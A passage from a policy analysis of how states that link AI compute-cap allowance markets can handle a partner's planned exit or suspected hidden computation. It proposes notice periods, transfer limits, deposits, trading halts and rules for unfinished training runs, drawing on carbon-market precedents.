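If only A's firms respond, they move 10 units of work forward. The joint price rises to 60 in the notice year and A's price falls to 60 the next year, so moving more would save nothing. If B's firms also respond, firms in each state move 15 units between the two years, and the price stays at 50 in both. A does nine times as much computing as B in the notice year. Over the two years, A uses 150 units, the same as if the link had lasted both years.

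In practice, developers could not move that much. A's firms would need a fifth more computing capacity than usual, though they could rent chips left idle in B, and their staff, data and new designs might not be ready. But if B is leaving because it fears A's lead, even a small rush by A's firms would work against B.

If banking were allowed, firms would save some of the allowances they would otherwise rush to use before the link ends. As in Pizer and Yates's model, firms in A would surrender B's allowances first and save their own. If they moved no work between years, they would save 10 allowances, and A would use 70 units in each year. A ban on banking protects a compute cap against better algorithms, but it could therefore encourage a rush when a link is about to end.

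Limiting transfers during the notice period is a more direct response. If B allowed transfers of no more than the usual 15 allowances, A could use at most 75 units that year, however much work its firms wanted to bring forward. The limit would also have to cover rented chips.

### Long notice or immediate suspension

Long notice suits a partner that is leaving for political reasons and still enforces its rules. It gives firms time to use up or sell foreign allowances, regulators time to separate their records, and developers time to finish expensive training runs. Papy argues that clearer procedures and compensation would have made Ontario's exit more predictable for firms. Twelve months' notice would cover a full year of compute reporting, though partners whose caps quadruple each year might prefer six months.

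A notice period makes little sense if B is hiding computation. In the earlier example, B's firms secretly kept using the 15 units they claimed to have given up, so each further month of trade would add more than one unit to the joint total. A needs to be able to stop trading immediately, without first proving its suspicion.

The power to suspend a link is easy to abuse. The Swiss treaty lets either side suspend the link on its own judgment until the dispute is over. If two rival AI states, A and B, had the same rule, B could accuse A of a breach and suspend the link just as A's leading developer was about to start its largest training run. Arbitration might clear A only after the run had lost its value. B might also try to cancel allowances it had already sold. The North American agreement recognises each party's authority to void allowances that firms hold or have already surrendered. A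 compute treaty should let a state cancel allowances it has sold only after inspectors whom both sides trust confirm fraud.

The two kinds of exit therefore need different terms. Those below are a proposal built on the Swiss and North American examples.

| | Planned exit | Suspected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | After 12 months' binding notice | The same day |
| New transfers | No more than the yearly average before notice | None |
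| Foreign allowances already held | Valid until the exit, then exchangeable at a rate fixed in the treaty | Recent ones on hold, older ones valid |
| Runs under way | May finish with allowances set aside before notice | May continue with domestic allowances, or pause |
| Proof | None | Evidence to trusted inspectors within 14 days |
| End | Permanent | After 60 days, unless the inspectors find grounds to continue |
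| Penalty for abuse | Loss of a deposit | Compensation for the delay |

The deposit is meant to give states a financial reason to respect the notice period, which Ontario lacked. Each state could leave money with a neutral bank equal to the value of its allowances held abroad, or 600 for the 12 allowances in the example. The deposit might not stop a determined government, since Ford's government gave up all its future auction revenue. But it would compensate the holders, or the partner that honoured their allowances.

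When A suspects B of cheating, it should put on hold only the allowances that came from B after the suspected cheating began. The registry must therefore record the date of each transfer as well as the issuing state. The Swiss treaty would stop firms from surrendering any foreign allowances, including those from years when nobody doubted the figures. California and Québec instead blocked new transfers and left imported allowances usable. A's hold would stop firms from surrendering the suspect allowances, as the Swiss treaty would, but leave earlier imports usable, as California and Québec did. If inspectors then found 15 hidden units, A could cancel up to 15 of the allowances on hold, and B would owe any shortfall from its next cap.

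A partner might also want to stop trading without making an accusation. Pizer and Yates suggest automatic halts when allowances flow in unusual patterns, similar to the halts stock exchanges use after large price swings. If transfers in one month reached three times the usual number, both registries could close the link for a few days while officials looked for the cause. A rush to train AI models would trigger the halt, as would fraud.

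Unfinished runs need separate rules, because under a deadline like the EU's, developers surrender allowances months after doing the work. Suppose a developer in A plans a run that needs 12 of B's allowances, and the link closes when the developer has used 7 units of compute. In a planned exit, the developer could finish the run with B's allowances if it had registered the run and set aside all 12 before B gave notice. Developers who registered runs later would have to finish them before the exit or use A's allowances for the remainder. This would keep developers from announcing large runs on the last day and completing them years afterwards.

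Under a suspension for suspected cheating, the developer could replace the last 5 allowances with A's at 80 each, paying 400 to replace allowances that had cost it 250. If it could not find any, it would save a copy of the partly trained model and pause. Idle chips cost money, and a 60-day delay could let a competitor get ahead. The 7 units already used are harder to deal with if B's allowances prove unsound, because the developer may have bought them honestly and cancelling them would not undo the training. A should let the developer surrender those allowances, and should itself recover the 7 units from B's deposit or from future caps.
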